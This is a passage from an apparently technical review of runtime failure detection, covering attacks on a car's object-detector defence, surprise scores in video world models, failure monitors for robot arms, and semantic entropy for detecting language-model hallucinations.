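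### What is a more expensive attack worth?

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) report in *FlyTrap* that attacks optimised to look consistent over time have got past some defences of this type. No check can detect an attack if everything the check compares still agrees, as with false data in a power grid. But an attacker on the road has less freedom than one who can enter any meter reading, because the real car still moves like a car.

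In the simulated attacks on real videos, an attacker who used the largest patch but did not try to evade PercepGuard fooled the detector on 93% of objects, and PercepGuard caught every case. An adaptive attacker, who also tried to evade PercepGuard, fooled both on 12.6% of objects. That is a large reduction, but the attacker may be able to try again. If attempts were independent, five would give about a 49% chance of at least one success.

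About three quarters of the adaptive attempts would also set off an alarm, so a determined attacker would risk being noticed. This deterrent is weak if the car already raises hundreds of false alarms an hour.

Man and colleagues estimated that a screen large enough to fool the version of the detector that doesn't use speeds could cost about $40,000. They estimated that a suitable projector would cost about $13,000 for use at night and $375,000 for use in daylight. These prices would stop most pranksters, but not a well-funded group. Equipment also tends to get cheaper, and one attack may work on many cars that run the same software.

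The benefit also depends on what the car does after an alarm. If an attacker makes another car look like a person to cause an emergency stop, and the monitor responds with an emergency stop, the attack still succeeds. Ignoring the suspect object would be worse, because the alarm could be false and the object could be a real pedestrian. Man and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the anomaly to the planning software and keeping the object in view. Replacing the label automatically, as the 2026 system does, could avoid the needless stop, but a false alarm could then cause a correctly labelled pedestrian to be relabelled as something else.

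## Surprise in video models shown impossible events

The checks on detectors and trackers require an engineer to decide in advance what to compare, such as labels from one frame to the next. A model that has learned to predict video could in principle catch any impossible event, because its prediction covers the whole scene. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. On simple scenes, the best models have a larger prediction error on the impossible video in nearly every pair, but prediction error works poorly for detecting an impossible event in a single video.

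### From infants to paired videos

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant watches two similar scenes, one of which contains something impossible. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and come out the other side in one scene but not in the other. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to still exist. Experiments like this suggest that infants represent hidden objects by the age of 3.5 months, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*.

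Infants can look longer for simpler reasons than surprise, such as preferring one of the pictures. Psychologists therefore let them get used to the scene first, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Researchers use a video model's prediction error in place of looking time and call it surprise. To rule out simpler causes, they compare two videos that are identical except for the impossible event. *IntPhys 2*, a benchmark by Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), groups its videos in fours. In one group, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible without the brick and impossible with it. A model that has larger errors for one kind of movement will therefore get one pair right and the other wrong, which is no better than guessing.

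### How V-JEPA turns prediction error into surprise

V-JEPA is a video model from Meta that learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. One network, the encoder, converts video into numbers called a representation. Another, the predictor, estimates the representation of the hidden part rather than its pixels. This training tends to make the encoder keep predictable information, such as where objects are, and drop unpredictable detail.

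Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used the trained networks to predict the next few frames instead of a hidden patch. They defined surprise at time t as

S_t = ‖ p(f(V_{t:t+C})) − g(V_{t:t+C+M}) ‖₁

Here f encodes C frames of context, and p predicts the representation of the M frames that follow. A second encoder, g, processes the whole stretch of video, but only its output for the M future frames is kept. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the prediction were (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and the real representation (0.3, 0.4, 0.4), the surprise would be 0.1 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.6.

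On the IntPhys benchmark, the context and the prediction together covered 16 frames, or about two seconds. The researchers repeated the calculation starting at every other frame, then used either the average or the maximum as the score for the whole video.

### Results by benchmark and by principle

The largest V-JEPA model gave the impossible video the higher surprise score in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes. It did so in 66% of pairs on GRASP, another simulated benchmark, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. A model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks.

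For a breakdown by physical principle, Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller version five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks. These are the principles on which training clearly helped:

| Principle | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Continuity (no teleporting) | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Constant shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
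| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |

Training made no clear difference for constant colour, solidity or collisions on GRASP, or for gravity and solidity on InfLevel. Those two InfLevel tests depend on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, but V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time. The researchers chose the context length that worked best for each principle, so these figures are closer to a best case than to what a monitor with fixed settings would achieve.

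Results are much weaker on IntPhys 2, which has photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods with objects out of sight. The V-JEPA model that scored 98% on IntPhys scored 54% here, and its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%. People scored 96%, even though they judged each video on its own.

Even 57.5% may be too high, because Bordes and colleagues report each model's best run. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, measured 52% for a V-JEPA 2 model of the same size. To see whether more lifelike experience would help, they also trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by young children, and it scored 50%. In the examples they plotted, surprise rose and fell in nearly the same way for the possible and impossible videos, so a little noise could decide which had the higher average.

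### Ranking a pair is easier than judging one video

A monitor on a robot or a car has to determine from a single video, with no matched video for comparison, whether the surprise is high enough to raise an alarm. In a test closer to this task, Garrido and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen impossible video scores lower than a randomly chosen possible one, when the two need not show the same scene.

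| Principle (IntPhys test set) | Error rate, matched pairs | Error rate, unmatched videos | People, unmatched videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.3% | 19.2% | 24% |
| Constant shape | 0.0% | 21.9% | 26% |
| Continuity | 0.1% | 29.7% | 38% |

V-JEPA did better than people on both tasks, but it was nearly perfect only when the videos were matched. When the impossible event happened behind a screen, the error rate for continuity was 44%, close to chance.

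Scenes differ in how hard they are to predict. In a smaller set of IntPhys videos about object permanence, an impossible event raised a video's average surprise by about 0.008, while average surprise among the possible videos had a standard deviation of 0.016. Subtracting one matched video's surprise from the other's cancels the difficulty of the scene and leaves the 0.008 difference. A threshold applied to a single video doesn't remove this variation.

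Using the maximum surprise instead of the average helps with single videos because it picks out the most surprising moment. But ordinary events, such as an object entering the picture, also cause peaks. In the same set, the maximum averaged about 0.61 for impossible videos and 0.577 for possible ones, and the possible ones had a standard deviation of 0.024. If the scores for possible videos follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.60 would flag about one in six of them. The clips last about seven seconds, so a monitor with that error rate would raise roughly 90 false alarms an hour.

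The chi-square test used in tracking avoids this problem by dividing each residual by its expected size. V-JEPA's surprise isn't scaled this way, so an error of 0.6 might be normal for a busy street but alarming for an empty table. A threshold could work better for a camera that always watches similar scenes, such as one above a robot arm.

### A ball, a platform and a gap

Even a well-chosen threshold fails if surprise depends on something other than physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested for this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* They simulated a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a gap. The ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only with the platform, and continuing to fall only with the gap.

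They made 256 versions of these four cases by varying the ball's size, starting position and colour, and the camera's position. They gave a large V-JEPA 2 model the first second of each clip and measured its prediction error over the next three seconds.

The error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it, so it did not track whether the motion was possible. Over the gap, where the ball stopped in the impossible clips, those clips averaged 0.0069 more error than the possible ones. On the platform, where the ball kept moving in the impossible clips, they averaged 0.0067 less.

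The researchers then chose the threshold that worked best on 24 other versions and applied it unchanged to the 256. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lawful clips that pass and the share of impossible clips that the threshold flags, so guessing gives 50%.

| Setting | Lawful event | Impossible event | False alarms | Missed failures | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ball stops | Ball falls through | 100% | 45.7% | 27.2% |
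| Gap | Ball falls | Ball stops in mid-air | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
| Both | | | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% |

When the test includes the platform, the surprise threshold flags every ball that lands normally. Testing only the gap would have given 81% accuracy with the same threshold, and might have led to the conclusion that surprise detects violations of gravity.

Moving the threshold would not fix this. On the platform, a physically possible clip scored higher than an impossible one about 92% of the time, so any threshold that catches most of the impossible clips also flags nearly all the possible ones. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would improve the results on the platform but ruin them over the gap.

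The test used one kind of simulated scene, with a few camera positions and colours, so the 69% false-alarm rate won't apply to other settings. The result still casts some doubt on the 98% that the earlier V-JEPA scored for support on GRASP. GRASP's videos were not designed to be compared in pairs, and Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks could do well on some of them. A high score on GRASP could also come partly from the type of motion.

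### Still pictures and changed colours

Hristov and colleagues also measured surprise in videos without surprising events. They cut 192 simulated videos of colliding objects, falling dominoes and similar events into 16-frame windows, then made still versions of each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame. In about 84% of windows, the error on the moving original was no higher than the average error on its still versions.

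In a smaller trial with unedited videos, six of the ten had at least one high-scoring window with almost no movement. Editing can't explain those scores, though it might explain some of the scores for the still versions, since an object frozen in mid-fall defies gravity.

Changing the hue throughout a window of video, or darkening it, also lowered the average error, although the physical events were the same. In a simulated task where an agent pushes a block, the researchers tested models that predict the result of an action. Giving these models the wrong action raised their error, as expected. But for one of them, a change of colour raised the error 16 times as much as a wrong action did in a matched comparison. This is weaker evidence of a flaw than the fall in error when the colour differed throughout a window, because an object that suddenly changes colour is itself a violation.

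### Surprise away from the violation

A score for a whole video can also be right for the wrong reason. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked when and where in the picture the two videos in each pair differ. They then compared a score averaged over everything the model predicted with one that covered only the marked region.

In the main example, the two scores gave different verdicts on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). The local score was right on 24 of these and the global score on 19. Both were right on 47 pairs and both wrong on 60. With averaging, background errors can therefore outweigh a correct local signal, or produce a correct verdict when the local signal is wrong.

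The 28.7% comes from early in the training of a small V-JEPA model, when each score was right less than half the time. The scores agreed on about 89% of pairs both before training began and at the end of it, so agreement alone doesn't mean that a model has learned any physics.

On pairs that test continuity, the model that Su and colleagues trained on children's videos was about 80% accurate with the global score but 54% accurate with the local one. Most of its apparent success came from parts of the video where nothing impossible happened.

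A live monitor could not calculate the local score as Xu and Cai do, because they find the region by comparing the impossible video with its matching possible version. Their method is a way to test a monitor before anyone relies on it.

### What the encoder keeps and the predictor loses

Video models can still contain some physical information. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on V-JEPA 2's representations of IntPhys 2 videos, and it labelled 58% of new videos correctly as possible or impossible. The same method gave 49% for a model trained to predict pixels and 50% for basic colour and motion statistics, so V-JEPA 2's advantage is real but small. A similar classifier identified which of four colour treatments a video had received with 98% accuracy.

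Xie and Alanwar (2026) found a much larger gap between what V-JEPA 2 stores and what it predicts. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, they rendered a ball moving across a patterned background, then hid the strip it was travelling along. The predictor had to fill in the strip, and they compared its output with the encoder's representations of two versions of the scene, one with the ball still there and one with it gone.

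Immediately after the ball was hidden, the prediction was closer to the world with the ball in 92% of scenes, but about a quarter of a second later this fell to 0%. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, the figure averaged 41% from half a second on, whereas copying the last visible representation would have given at least 97%.

The researchers then enclosed the ball in a box. For the next 3.5 seconds, a classifier could still identify the contents of the box from the encoder's representation at least 91% of the time. But after half a second, the same kind of classifier found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes.

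This matters for failure detection because surprise depends on the predictor. If the predicted scene no longer contains the ball, a ball that really vanishes matches the prediction, and a ball that correctly reappears can raise the surprise score.

How quickly the predictor loses the ball depends on what else is visible. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the surrounding picture, as in V-JEPA's training, the same model kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. This may be because the training rewards filling a gap from its surroundings at the same instant, which does little to teach the predictor to use the past.

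A little extra training also repairs the loss, at least in simple scenes. After 3,000 steps on simulated boxes, the predictor kept the enclosed ball in 100% of scenes, up from 5%. It still predicted an empty box when the box had never held a ball. The model's IntPhys score rose from 84% to 93%, but extra training without any boxes raised it too. And the model had already scored 84% while losing a moving ball almost at once. A good IntPhys score is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects.

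### Systems with explicit expectations

Earlier systems represented objects directly. ADEPT, which Smith and colleagues introduced in 2019, kept a rough probabilistic description of each object and simulated how the objects would move. It was therefore designed to keep estimating where hidden objects were, as a tracker does. PLATO, which Piloto and colleagues introduced in 2022, learned its physical expectations from video, but its input was already divided into objects.

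In such a system, an engineer can see which object an alarm concerns, but someone has to supply the objects or a method for finding them, and errors at that stage carry over to later ones. An object-based method from 2020 that relied on outlines wrongly ranked 12% of IntPhys's object-permanence pairs and 41% of its continuity pairs. V-JEPA, which has no built-in notion of an object, got well under 1% wrong on both.

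*PhysTrace*, by Yoo, Jung and colleagues (2026), puts the expectations into words. Once a second, it gives the latest two seconds of footage to a language model that accepts video. The language model writes one description of what is visible and another of what should be visible, given a list of earlier events. A separate model scores how well the second description matches the footage. A low score suggests a violation, and the video's overall score is the lowest of these.

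To keep the list of events short, the system adds an observation only when an object appears, a movement starts or something else changes. If a ball vanishes, the system soon adds its disappearance to the list, and later expectations no longer include the ball. The score should therefore drop when the violation occurs and then recover, which helps locate the violation.

PhysTrace ranked 67.2% of IntPhys 2 pairs correctly. When the researchers asked the same language model directly whether each video was possible, it was right 53.5% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because PhysTrace compared matched pairs and the language model judged one video at a time. V-JEPA 2 also compared pairs, and it scored about 50% in this test.

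The clearest evidence for the method is that its accuracy fell to 50.4% without its list of earlier events. That list therefore accounts for nearly all of the method's improvement over guessing. When the method kept every observation instead of a selection, its accuracy was 64.6%.

PhysTrace can also show when a violation happened. On selected clearer scenes, its lowest score fell within the right period in 70% to 77% of impossible videos, depending on the language model, compared with 61% for the better of two V-JEPA 2 models. An operator could read the expected description next to the footage and judge whether the alarm makes sense. But 67% on matched pairs is still far too low for a usable alarm, since applying a threshold to single videos would be harder still.

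### Generated worlds when the camera turns away

Models that generate video can be tested in a related way, because they have to redraw a hidden object when it comes back into view. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 such models the first half of a short animation and had them generate the rest. In one task, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and reopen. Each object should still be in the box that closed over it.

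The researchers also trained a model on 1.5 million animations of this kind. In blind comparisons, people ranked it first among the four models that continue a video directly. It was rated 1,680 and the two leading commercial systems 1,724, which implies that people would prefer either of them to this model about 56% of the time. These ratings rank the models but don't measure how often each one gets the hidden object right.

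Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested 23 models on 9,600 videos to see whether they keep track of an event that continues out of view. In one example, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. When the camera returns, the cat should be on the bed. In the typical failure, it was still on the floor, as though the event had paused while out of view.

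In most of the videos, the object never left and returned clearly enough to judge. The most visually consistent models often kept the object in the picture, so those videos could not be used for the test. Among the models that brought objects back most often, the returned object's condition scored between 0.62 and 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model produced these scores by answering questions about each video, so they are not the share of videos that were right. In one family of models, increasing the size about tenfold lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.62.

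Changes that leave an object in place, such as folding or tipping over, were harder for the models than movements to a new position. The model that brought objects back most often scored 0.71 when the object had moved and 0.56 when it had changed in place. Its stored 3D record of the scene helps it redraw what the camera has already recorded, but can't contain a change that happened out of view.

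A rule against vanishing objects would not catch the cat that stays on the floor. This is a coherent error because the cat still exists, looks the same, and has not suddenly changed position. To detect it, a monitor would need its own estimate of what the cat did while the camera pointed elsewhere.

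## Failure alarms for robot arms

A robot arm that repeats one task is easier for a learned monitor to check than open-ended video, because the scene changes little from run to run and the monitor can use motor commands as well as camera images.

Many robot arms now run on a policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements. Engineers usually train it by imitation, on recordings of people operating the robot to do the task. The policy can fail when conditions differ from those in the recordings. The monitor meant to detect these failures often has to be trained only on successful runs, because causing failures on purpose can damage the robot and its surroundings.

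### Comparing successive plans

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced a monitor called Sentinel. Its first part checks whether a policy keeps to its plan. In a typical setup, the policy plans 16 short movements, carries out the first four, takes a new camera image and plans 16 more. The last 12 of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 12 of the new one, so the monitor can compare them.

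A robot arm that plans ahead implicitly predicts how the scene will change. If that prediction is right, its new plan should resemble the old one.

Comparing one old plan with one new plan isn't enough, because these policies are partly random. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the policy may plan to go left in one sample and right in the next. Sentinel therefore samples 32 or 256 plans at each step, depending on the task, and compares the old group with the new one:

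D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

S is the average similarity between a plan from one group and a plan from the other. Suppose two plans have a similarity of 1 if they pass the obstacle on the same side and 0 if they don't. If both groups are split evenly between left and right, the distance D is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. If the old plans all go left and the new ones all go right, D = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Sentinel adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, so it can also catch a policy whose plans shift slightly but constantly.

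In one simulated task, two arms had to close the lids of a box. When the researchers changed the box's size and proportions, the policy's success rate fell from 91% to 41%. Across the original and changed boxes, the plan check caught 99% of failures and passed 94% of successful runs. Methods that compare camera images with those from earlier successful runs caught every failure with the changed boxes, but they also raised an alarm on every successful run, while the plan check passed 93% of those runs.

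### Steady plans that are wrong

A policy can also confidently put an object in the wrong place, or stop moving. Its successive plans are then consistent, so the error is coherent, like a language model giving the same wrong answer every time. In tests where most failures were of this kind, the plan check caught only 44% of failures.

Sentinel's second part is a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images). It receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It generates questions about the video, answers them, and then decides whether the robot is still on course. It needs the video because, when given only a single image, it flagged every run in the box task. Using both parts raised detection from 44% to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by about 7 percentage points.

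The researchers also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes passed | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan check | 80% | 90% | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 90% | 100% | 12.9 s |
| Both | 100% | 90% | 9.6 s |

There were only ten failed and ten successful runs. Catching all ten failures is compatible with a true detection rate of about 70%.

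### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Sentinel and many later monitors set their thresholds by conformal calibration, which needs no examples of failure. With 99 successful runs and a target of at most 5% false alarms, the steps are:

1. Run the monitor on all 99 runs and record the highest score in each.
2. Sort the 99 peak scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate the rank (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95, rounding up if necessary.
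4. Use the 95th smallest peak as the threshold.

Suppose the robot completes another run successfully under the same conditions. If its peak score is sorted together with the 99 earlier ones, it is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. It causes a false alarm only if it is one of the top five, so the chance is 5 in 100. Because the method uses each run's peak score, this is the chance of a false alarm at any point in the run, however many times the monitor checks.

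With 19 successful runs, the same formula gives rank 19, so the threshold is the highest peak. With fewer than 19 runs, a 5% guarantee is impossible. Agia and colleagues had ten calibration runs for the chair task, so the best possible guarantee was 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs an engineer might have collected. With 19 runs, the threshold's actual false-alarm rate has about a 14% chance of being above 10%.

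The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the monitor catches. A monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it while catching only about 5% of failures. Agia and colleagues note that engineers would also need data from failed runs to guarantee a detection rate. The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change, for example because a gripper wears out or someone moves a lamp, since a new run's score is no longer equally likely to rank anywhere among the earlier scores.

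### Requiring two warning signs

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that comparing plans can give a score above zero even when nothing is wrong. In the obstacle example, if the old plans are split evenly between left and right and the policy then commits to the left, D = 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. In their tests on a simulated task of pushing two blocks into matching boxes, the plan check caught only 9% of failures. They also found that adding up scores over a whole run catches failures largely because failed runs last longer, which makes the alarm late.

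The FIPER monitor uses two scores. For the observation score, a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network on images from successful runs. The score is the size of the difference between the two networks' outputs, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar images.

The action score measures how scattered the policy's sampled plans are at one moment. It divides the space around the robot into cells and calculates the entropy,

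−Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of plans that fall in each cell. If half the plans go to one cell on the left and half to one on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If they spread evenly over eight cells, it is 3 bits. A choice between two clear options therefore gets a low score, even if the options are far apart.

FIPER adds up each score over a recent window and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. A new tablecloth might raise the observation score even though the policy works normally, and the policy might briefly produce scattered plans in a familiar scene but still succeed. Requiring both totals to be high filters out many of these false alarms.

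The researchers tested three kinds of threshold on three simulated tasks and two real ones. The averages were:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures predicted | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal, varying over the run | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% |
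| Either score is high | Set separately for each moment | 100% | 95% |
| Either score is high | Conformal, varying over the run | 98% | 82% |
| Either score is high | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |

Requiring both scores removed most of the false alarms at every threshold. But the threshold that detected 91% of failures has no guarantee, and its false-alarm rate is high. If one run in ten fails, 1,000 runs would produce 91 correct alarms and 315 false ones.

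Even the conformal thresholds produced false alarm rates of 13% to 16%, against an average target of 5.5%. About 70% of the test runs had changed objects or starting positions, so the conformal guarantee did not apply to them. The researchers also used the same successful runs to train the observation score and set its threshold, which, strictly speaking, the proof does not allow.

Neither score is really a coherence check. The observation score measures unfamiliarity, and the action score measures indecision at one moment.

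### Predicting what the cameras will show

Several monitors from 2026 use a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, usually given the robot's commands. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on recordings of a two-armed robot plugging in cables in a data centre while a technician controlled it remotely. The usual failure was a dropped cable.

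The main score is the world model's uncertainty about the next moment. With it, the monitor correctly classified 95.1% of failed runs and 87.9% of normal ones. Using prediction error instead gave 87.5% and 88.3%. The best competing method, which estimates how likely each observation is among normal ones, gave 91.3% and 86.8%. However, the test had only nine failed and seven normal runs, so the 3.8-percentage-point lead on failures amounts to about a third of a run.

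*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test on a surgical robot. In simulation, the robot picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. In the real world, it pulled back artificial tissue and inserted a shunt. The test covered 20 types of failure, with 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones.

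Their world model uses four recent images and the next four commands to learn the range of outcomes that normally follow. It does this by learning to turn random noise into a realistic outcome. Run in reverse, it turns the actual outcome into a noise value ε, and the score is

r = ‖ε / σ‖²

where σ is the normal spread of the noise. An ordinary outcome gives an ε near the centre of the bell curve and a strange one gives an ε far from it. Like the chi-square test in tracking, the score allows for how much the outcome normally varies.

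These are the results with a camera on the robot's wrist, except that the action score does not use a particular camera view:

| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| World model, outcome score r | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| The same, without the commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Likelihood of each observation | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Observation score adapted from FIPER | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Action score adapted from FIPER | 29.4% | 0% |
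| World model, plain prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Small vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% |
| World model, uncertainty | 4.1% | 0% |

Over four training runs of the world model, the outcome score detected an average of 93.4% of failures, with a 4.7% false alarm rate. Detection varied much more with camera position than between training runs, falling to 46.2% with a fixed camera farther from the instrument.

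The uncertainty score that did best on the cables detected almost no failures here. The two teams calculated it differently, which may explain part of the gap. But uncertainty measures how hard the next moment is to predict, not whether the prediction came true. If a ring slips out of the gripper in a familiar scene, the world model's uncertainty can be low even though its prediction is wrong.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses longer tasks and, unlike the other papers, trains its detector on failed runs as well as successful ones. A version of V-JEPA 2 that accepts robot commands predicts what will happen next, and a second network uses the sequence of predictions to estimate whether the run will fail. This network never directly compares a prediction with the actual result, so it could learn what failing runs typically look like without testing coherence.

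Foresight's balanced accuracy was 78% on simulated household chores that averaged 8,557 steps, compared with 64% for the best alternative. On tabletop tasks averaging 253 steps, it was 94%, compared with 88%. These figures somewhat overstate every method's accuracy, because the researchers reported the results for each method's best alarm setting. Foresight's lead on the chores was smaller on a measure that doesn't depend on the alarm setting. It gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 76% of the time, compared with 72% for the best alternative. On real arms running four different policies, Foresight's figure on this measure ranged from 79% to 93%.

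A detector trained on one policy did not always work on another. When Foresight was trained on a policy called π0.5 and tested on one called ACT, it ranked runs correctly 94% of the time. When it was trained on ACT and tested on π0.5, that fell to 56%. One possible reason is that π0.5 can recover from mistakes. If it fails to pick up a toy lion, it may pick up the banana and then return for the lion, while ACT may fail the run. A detector trained on ACT could therefore learn to treat any missed grasp as a failed run.

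### Incoherent or merely unfamiliar?

A world model can raise an alarm because the robot's commands did not have their expected effect, or only because the scene looks unlike the training data. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) treats high prediction error as a sign of unfamiliar conditions, and explicitly assumes that the policy will be uncertain there too. This assumption is often reasonable, but Sentinel's box task shows that a policy can succeed with unfamiliar objects.

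An experiment to separate the two explanations would vary appearance and behaviour independently:

| | Scene responds normally to commands | Scene does not respond normally |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar appearance | Ordinary run: no alarm | Frozen camera: a coherence check should raise an alarm |
| Unfamiliar appearance | Recoloured object: only an unfamiliarity detector should raise an alarm | Both should raise an alarm |

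Ward and colleagues simulated a robot pushing a T-shaped block that was normally blue. Their uncertainty score rose when they made the block green or orange, and also when they reduced its friction. A green block breaks no physical law, so the score responds at least partly to unfamiliarity. In the cable task, it also rose during ordinary grasp attempts, which made up only a small part of the training data.

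Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that incoherence can be detected. In one test, the camera froze and kept repeating a normal-looking image, which no longer changed when the robot moved. The outcome score detected nine of these ten failures, the version without commands detected two, and the likelihood score detected one. In another test, the robot's movements did not match its commands. The outcome score detected all 20 failures, the version without commands detected 11, and the likelihood score detected six.

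The outcome score may also respond to unfamiliarity. With the wrist camera, it caught all 20 failures that began from an unusual starting position. Those runs all failed, and the successful test runs had no deliberate changes, so the tests don't show whether the score would also raise an alarm on a harmless change, such as a recoloured object.

With the fixed camera, the outcome score caught three of the 20 failures with unusual starts, while the likelihood score caught 19. Huang and colleagues suggest that if the recent images are already abnormal, what follows may look normal by comparison. A monitor that only tests whether events follow from one another can therefore miss a task that was wrong from the start. Raising an alarm when either score was high increased fixed-camera detection from 46% to 64%, with no false alarms in the 80 successful runs.

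A simple test of Foresight would pair the video of a successful run with commands from a different run. If the failure score barely changed, the detector would not be using the relation between commands and results.

### Delay and response

Sentinel's plan check takes negligible computing time, but its vision-language model took an average of 14 seconds to reply. That is too slow to prevent a collision, though it may be acceptable for detecting that a robot has stalled. Ward and colleagues' monitor produced more than nine scores a second. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. On the real robot, the average delay ranged from 0.07 seconds for a lost grip on tissue to 1.7 seconds for a frozen camera.

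Unlike a lander, an arm can often stop, and Sentinel halts the robot as soon as either part raises an alarm. But stopping can do harm, because a surgical robot that freezes while pulling on tissue keeps pulling on it.

Retrying works only if the cause has gone away. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example in *Physical AI* of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grip may be unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. If the estimate is wrong and the robot doesn't look again, the next attempt will probably miss as well.

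A monitor can be more useful if it identifies what has changed. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, built such a monitor for a small robotic crane. It estimates physical properties, such as each motor's strength, from how the crane responds to commands, and it scores the prediction error separately. A weakening motor mainly changes the estimated properties, while a knock to the load mainly raises the prediction error.

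In 240 real runs, the system used only external cameras and classified anomalies 26% better than the strongest alternative. It also identified the weakening motor 88% of the time when its loss of strength was within the range covered in training. An operator could then repair that motor instead of repeating the movement.

Asking a person for help is safer than retrying, but false alarms take up that person's time. FIPER's most sensitive rule raises an alarm when either of its two scores is high, and with it the robot would ask for help on about a third of its successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest using this rule and accepting the extra false alarms if a failure could hurt someone or damage expensive equipment.

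If stopping is safe, the robot could pause at the first fast alarm while a person or a slower model checks the video, then resume, retry or give up. A false alarm would then briefly delay the task instead of ending it. Huang and colleagues leave recovery to future work, so their 95.6% measures how many failures the monitor detected, not how many tasks a robot could have saved.

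## Contradictions among a language model's answers

A robot's monitor can compare a prediction with the next camera image, but a language model that answers a factual question usually gets no new observation to check its answer against. A user can instead ask the same question again or ask related questions. If the answers cannot all be true, at least one is wrong. These checks only compare the model's answers with each other, so they miss errors that the model makes consistently.

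### Asking the same question ten times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

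Comparing the exact words would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy therefore compares meanings:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Another language model can judge this.
3. Calculate p, the share of answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p × log₂ p, as FIPER does for a robot's plans.

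| Ten answers about sotorasib | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten mean G12C | 0 bits |
| Nine mean G12C, one means G12D | 0.47 bits |
| Six mean G12C, four mean G12D | 0.97 bits |
| Ten different meanings | 3.32 bits |
| All ten mean G12D | 0 bits |

The last row is a coherent error. It gets the same score as ten correct answers.

Researchers usually rate such a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the wording.

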